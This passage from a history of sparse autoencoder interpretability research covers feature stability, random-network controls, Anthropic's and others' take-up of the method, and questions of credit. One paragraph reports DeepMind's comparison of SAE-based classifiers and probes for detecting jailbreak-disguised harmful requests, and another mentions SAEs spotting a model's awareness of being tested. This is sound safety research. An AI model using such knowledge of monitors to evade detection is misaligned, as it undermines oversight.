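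The unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space each time. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Several dictionaries can describe the same crowded plane, which is also the problem with the three-pointed star.

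Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Their results are strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as that list, but weaker evidence that no true list exists, since the SAEs in the experiment with planted features disagreed even though there was a true list. The disagreement still undermines Conjecture's hope that correctly sized dictionaries would converge on the true features by themselves.

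Conjecture's type of SAE, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, was much more consistent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of its features were stable and only 0.3% unstable. But it reconstructed its inputs less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active units. Consistency does not prove that the features are correct, because separate runs can make the same mistake, as some did in Marks and colleagues' experiment.

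### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers could instead judge features by whether they make sense. To do this at scale, they show a language model text on which a feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other text. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

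Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on anything the network has learned. The paper is the revised version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models. The scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

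A random network may score well because it preserves structure in its input. If the vector for a word is a sparse sum Dc, a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix W produces WDc, which has the same coefficients but different directions. An SAE could find those directions, and they would correspond to something real in the text, even though the network had not learned them. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible mechanism and leave open how much of the effect it explains.

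Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their result shows that a feature can be easy to describe without being part of anything the model has learned to compute.

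Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but kept every decoder column at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The restriction is fairly loose, since a column can meet it and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting direction. When they froze the columns completely, the SAEs explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of a similar type.

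Agreement between dictionaries does distinguish trained networks from random ones, at least in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds and found a large group of features that recurred across seeds in the trained model, but very few in a randomly initialised one, even though descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random network merely passes on a clean set of sparse features, because SAEs should then find the same ones each time. The random network may pass on too many features for a dictionary of that size, or place them too close together for an SAE to separate.

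## How Anthropic and others took up the method

### From replication to a paper

Other researchers pursued the method despite Conjecture's unclear results on a language model. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who had reproduced the experiments in June 2023, continued the work with Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey. Sharkey, who supervised the project, had by then moved to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that they were building on the Conjecture report and that it had motivated their work.

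They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. The loss had the same form as Conjecture's, but without the division by dictionary size that had distorted the earlier plots. The encoder and decoder shared their weights, so the same direction was used to detect and represent a feature. A training run used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on one GPU.

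Cunningham and colleagues compared the automated interpretability scores of SAE features with those of four alternatives: the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, principal components, and the directions from independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data least resemble a bell curve. GPT-4 wrote a description of each one, GPT-3.5 used it to predict activity, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers the SAE features scored far higher than any alternative. By layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Scores also varied within a single dictionary, where the first five features ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The two highest-scoring of these responded to the number 5 and the letter W.

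Heap and colleagues later obtained high scores of this kind from random networks, so a second experiment is more informative. The model had to supply the recipient's name in a sentence where one named person gives something to another. Cunningham and colleagues changed the recipient, recorded the feature activations on the new sentence, and copied some of them into the model while it processed the original. Shifting the output towards the new name took fewer copied values and smaller edits with SAE features than with principal components. An SAE trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity helped the features capture this behaviour.

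The dictionaries still lost a good deal of information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) from 25 to 40.

Two of the measures Conjecture used in place of a known answer also worked poorly. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the L1 coefficient, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark the right setting. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists. On MLP activations, many learned features in the middle and later layers were dead, sometimes so many that the live ones no longer outnumbered the neurons. Conjecture had seen the opposite pattern in its first two layers, so the number of dead features may depend on training details as much as on how many features there are to find.

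### What Anthropic already had

Anthropic's researchers knew of the Conjecture work from the start. Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author on Anthropic's main paper on the subject, for comments on the post. Conjecture also tested denoising autoencoders to follow up an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues.

Soon after the post appeared in December 2022, a commenter from Anthropic wrote that a team there had been doing very similar work, also training autoencoders to find sparse codes for activations. The team measured recovery by the distance between vectors instead of the angle, and was concentrating on making the method more robust and extending it to real data. But its artificial features were all uncorrelated and equally common, and it had not looked at dead neurons, loss stickiness or agreement with larger dictionaries, the post's ways of choosing the autoencoder's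 settings.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, reported that the team was now focusing on dictionary learning. The team cited Sharkey, Braun and Millidge for the method, for MMCS and for their heuristics on dictionary size, and thanked them for comments. But it had not settled on SAEs. Its experiments on artificial data used a classical dictionary learning algorithm, and it had found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to their settings.

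The notes also propose a different way to find the right dictionary size, by measuring how much information it takes to write down the dictionary and the coefficients together. A larger dictionary adds to this total, but sparser coefficients reduce it. On artificial data, the best trade-off between the total and the reconstruction error came at the true number of features, where MMCS was also highest. By October, Anthropic's team had found that on real activations the total did not generally track how interpretable the features were. Conjecture's substitute for a known answer had also failed on real activations.

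In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE that they called similar to Conjecture's. They chose an SAE because it can handle very large datasets and because classical algorithms might be "too strong", meaning they might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Exact sparse recovery is computationally hard, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the network.

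Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, more than 500 times as many vectors as Conjecture had used. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret, which fits Sharkey's suspicion that the 2022 SAEs had seen too little. Bricken and colleagues also reset dead neurons during training, pointing them at inputs the SAE reconstructed badly. Conjecture had taken dead neurons as a sign that the dictionary was too large.

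One of the resulting features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is highly active. No neuron responds in the same way, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of languages. Raising the feature's activation makes the model produce Arabic script. To check whether such features were specific to one network, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer with a different random seed. The median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its closest counterpart in the second transformer was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

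### Who deserves the credit

Bricken and colleagues described the interim reports by other groups as independent investigations that responded to *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also credited Sharkey, Braun and Millidge with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was pursuing them as one approach among several. In the same passage, they mistakenly wrote that Conjecture's six-layer model had one layer. Huben compared the two 2023 papers a few days after Anthropic's came out and wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but did not know how directly Conjecture's post had inspired Anthropic.

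The record supports a modest version of Huben's claim. Anthropic had itself proposed dictionary learning and was training autoencoders before it could have learned from the published post. It openly borrowed the metric and considered the heuristics. It is harder to say whether the post also led Anthropic to switch from classical algorithms to SAEs between May and October, since Bricken and colleagues gave technical reasons that did not rest on Conjecture's results.

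In a retrospective comment under the Conjecture post he co-wrote, Sharkey estimated that it had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. The publication dates support the lower part of that range. Cunningham and colleagues' paper appeared only weeks before Anthropic's, so without it the field would have waited a few weeks longer for a convincing demonstration on a language model. A gain of several months is plausible only if the post also sped up Anthropic's work.

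Beyond the delay, Bricken and colleagues would probably have had less independent support for their findings without Conjecture's post. They had studied a one-layer model and worried that its unusually simple structure might make the findings hard to generalise. They cited other groups' results on deeper models as a reason for confidence.

### Conjecture's two forecasts

Conjecture had warned that extracting a model's features could take more computation than training the model. That looked far too pessimistic for small models, since Cunningham and colleagues needed orders of magnitude less computation than the original training. In a harder test in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

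The method still worked at this scale. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception, and changing their activations altered the model's behaviour accordingly. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

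But Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in that one layer. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model. They therefore shared Conjecture's fear about a complete dictionary, but showed that an incomplete one was feasible and useful. Both groups were relying on judgement, because neither had a reliable estimate of the total number of features.

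The same experiment casts doubt on the rule behind Conjecture's figure of 100,000 features. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, which by that rule would make the dictionary too large, but Templeton and colleagues believed it was far too small. The number of live features was still rising, from about 1 million in the smallest SAE to 2.7 million in the next and nearly 12 million in the largest.

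Because of the expected cost, Conjecture had also forecast that building models without superposition would become more attractive. Anthropic had tried this and given it up. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained why with a small example. Suppose four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the neuron that mixes two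 features.

The argument applies to models with sparse activations. In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried sparse weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. One of them, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

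Some nodes in these circuits still responded to more than one thing in ordinary code, so the models were not fully monosemantic. Gao and colleagues also describe the models as extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Conjecture's preferred alternative has so far been less successful at making frontier models interpretable than the method it was meant to replace. A more promising use may be to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose hidden units are the sparse model's activations.

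### How the laboratories use SAEs now

In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. In 2025, the team tested whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods could not, then moved most of its effort away from SAEs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared two ways of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One used classifiers built on SAE features, and the other used a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. They expected the probe to do well on familiar data but thought that a classifier with only a few meaningful features might do better on new jailbreaks. The probe was nearly perfect on both. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not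 fit the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information. Smith and colleagues noted that the poor results could also mean the model has no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. They gave more weight to the overall pattern, because other groups had also failed to find clear advantages to using SAEs. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting misleading patterns in datasets, where SAEs had looked promising.

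Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. But SAE features had helped them notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their own data differed in irrelevant formatting, and they kept SAEs for this sort of exploration.

Anthropic also uses SAEs mainly to explore, but is more positive about them. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers take a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for the important active features, which might indicate distress or an awareness of being tested. But a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many about syntax or particular words. One experimental remedy is to average the model's activations over each turn of conversation before training the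 SAE. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time, though they were worse for telling turns apart.

Anthropic tried SAE features, among other tools, in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but the company now also has an alternative. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to turn the description back into a vector. This is still an autoencoder, but it has text in the middle instead of a list of coefficients. It avoids the work of interpreting each feature and the unpredictable gaps in an SAE's dictionary. But the descriptions sometimes contain false details, and the team presents the method as a complement to existing ones.

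### What SAEs left unsolved

Sharkey's retrospective predicted that SAEs would remain central to the field for the foreseeable future, but listed four problems with them:

- SAEs find directions that can be separated in the activations, which need not be the ones that matter to the network's computation. The features are probably too fine-grained.
- A dictionary does not show how features interact, so there is a gap between finding features and explaining circuits.
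- SAEs do not deal satisfactorily with polysemantic attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.
- The L1 penalty makes SAEs underestimate the strength of features.

Researchers have made most progress on the last problem. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed a new type of SAE to counter the biases of the L1 penalty (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). Anthropic dropped the plain L1 penalty too. The recipe in its *Circuits Updates* (2025), which Cunningham helped write after joining the company, uses a penalty that levels off as a feature's activation grows, so it does little to shrink strong activations. The recipe also replaces ReLU with a function that outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

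Sharkey and Braun have since moved from studying activations to studying the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced their first method for splitting a network's parameters into parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a later version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Sharkey and Braun now both work at the company Goodfire, and Sharkey is a core contributor to this work. The team mainly objects that SAEs and similar methods describe the activations without explaining how the weights compute them.

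The new method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. It trains the pieces so that only a few matter on any given input. Switching off the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output, and an adversary searches for the combinations that change it most. The method keeps the idea of an overcomplete dictionary, since there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

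In the 67-million-parameter model, about 10,000 pieces were in use, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Some pieces corresponded to computations spread over several attention heads, which is directly relevant to the third problem in Sharkey's list. The team also traced how pieces interact to produce particular outputs, and found less feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to divide one feature into several narrower ones.

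Switching off the unneeded pieces made the model less accurate. Depending on how the team did this, the model performed only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for an OpenAI SAE with 16 million features, which replaced just one layer of GPT-4, though the models are too different for a close comparison. The decomposition held up reasonably well against a brief search by the adversary but broke down completely under a longer one.

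### Was it right to publish early?

Conjecture's 2022 policy of publishing quick, rough results drew criticism. Sharkey thought the criticism undeserved and pointed to the two 2023 papers as a partial vindication, because two teams had been able to explore different directions in parallel. His case is strong for Cunningham and colleagues, who started from the post and had a paper nine months later, but weaker for Anthropic, which was already at work. Early publication did put Conjecture and Anthropic in touch about their methods, and commenters on the post found several weaknesses in the artificial data.

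Withholding the code made the work harder to take up because outside researchers had to rebuild the experiments from the description. The first public replications came six months after the post. The rebuilt code did expose the flaw in the L1 penalty.

The figure of 100,000 features, which Sharkey came to regret, did more damage. Readers made too much of it, and so did Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who drew on it both in their warning about cost and in their interest in models without superposition. The report would have lost little by leaving out the language-model results, because others built on its recovery of planted features, which did not depend on the language model.
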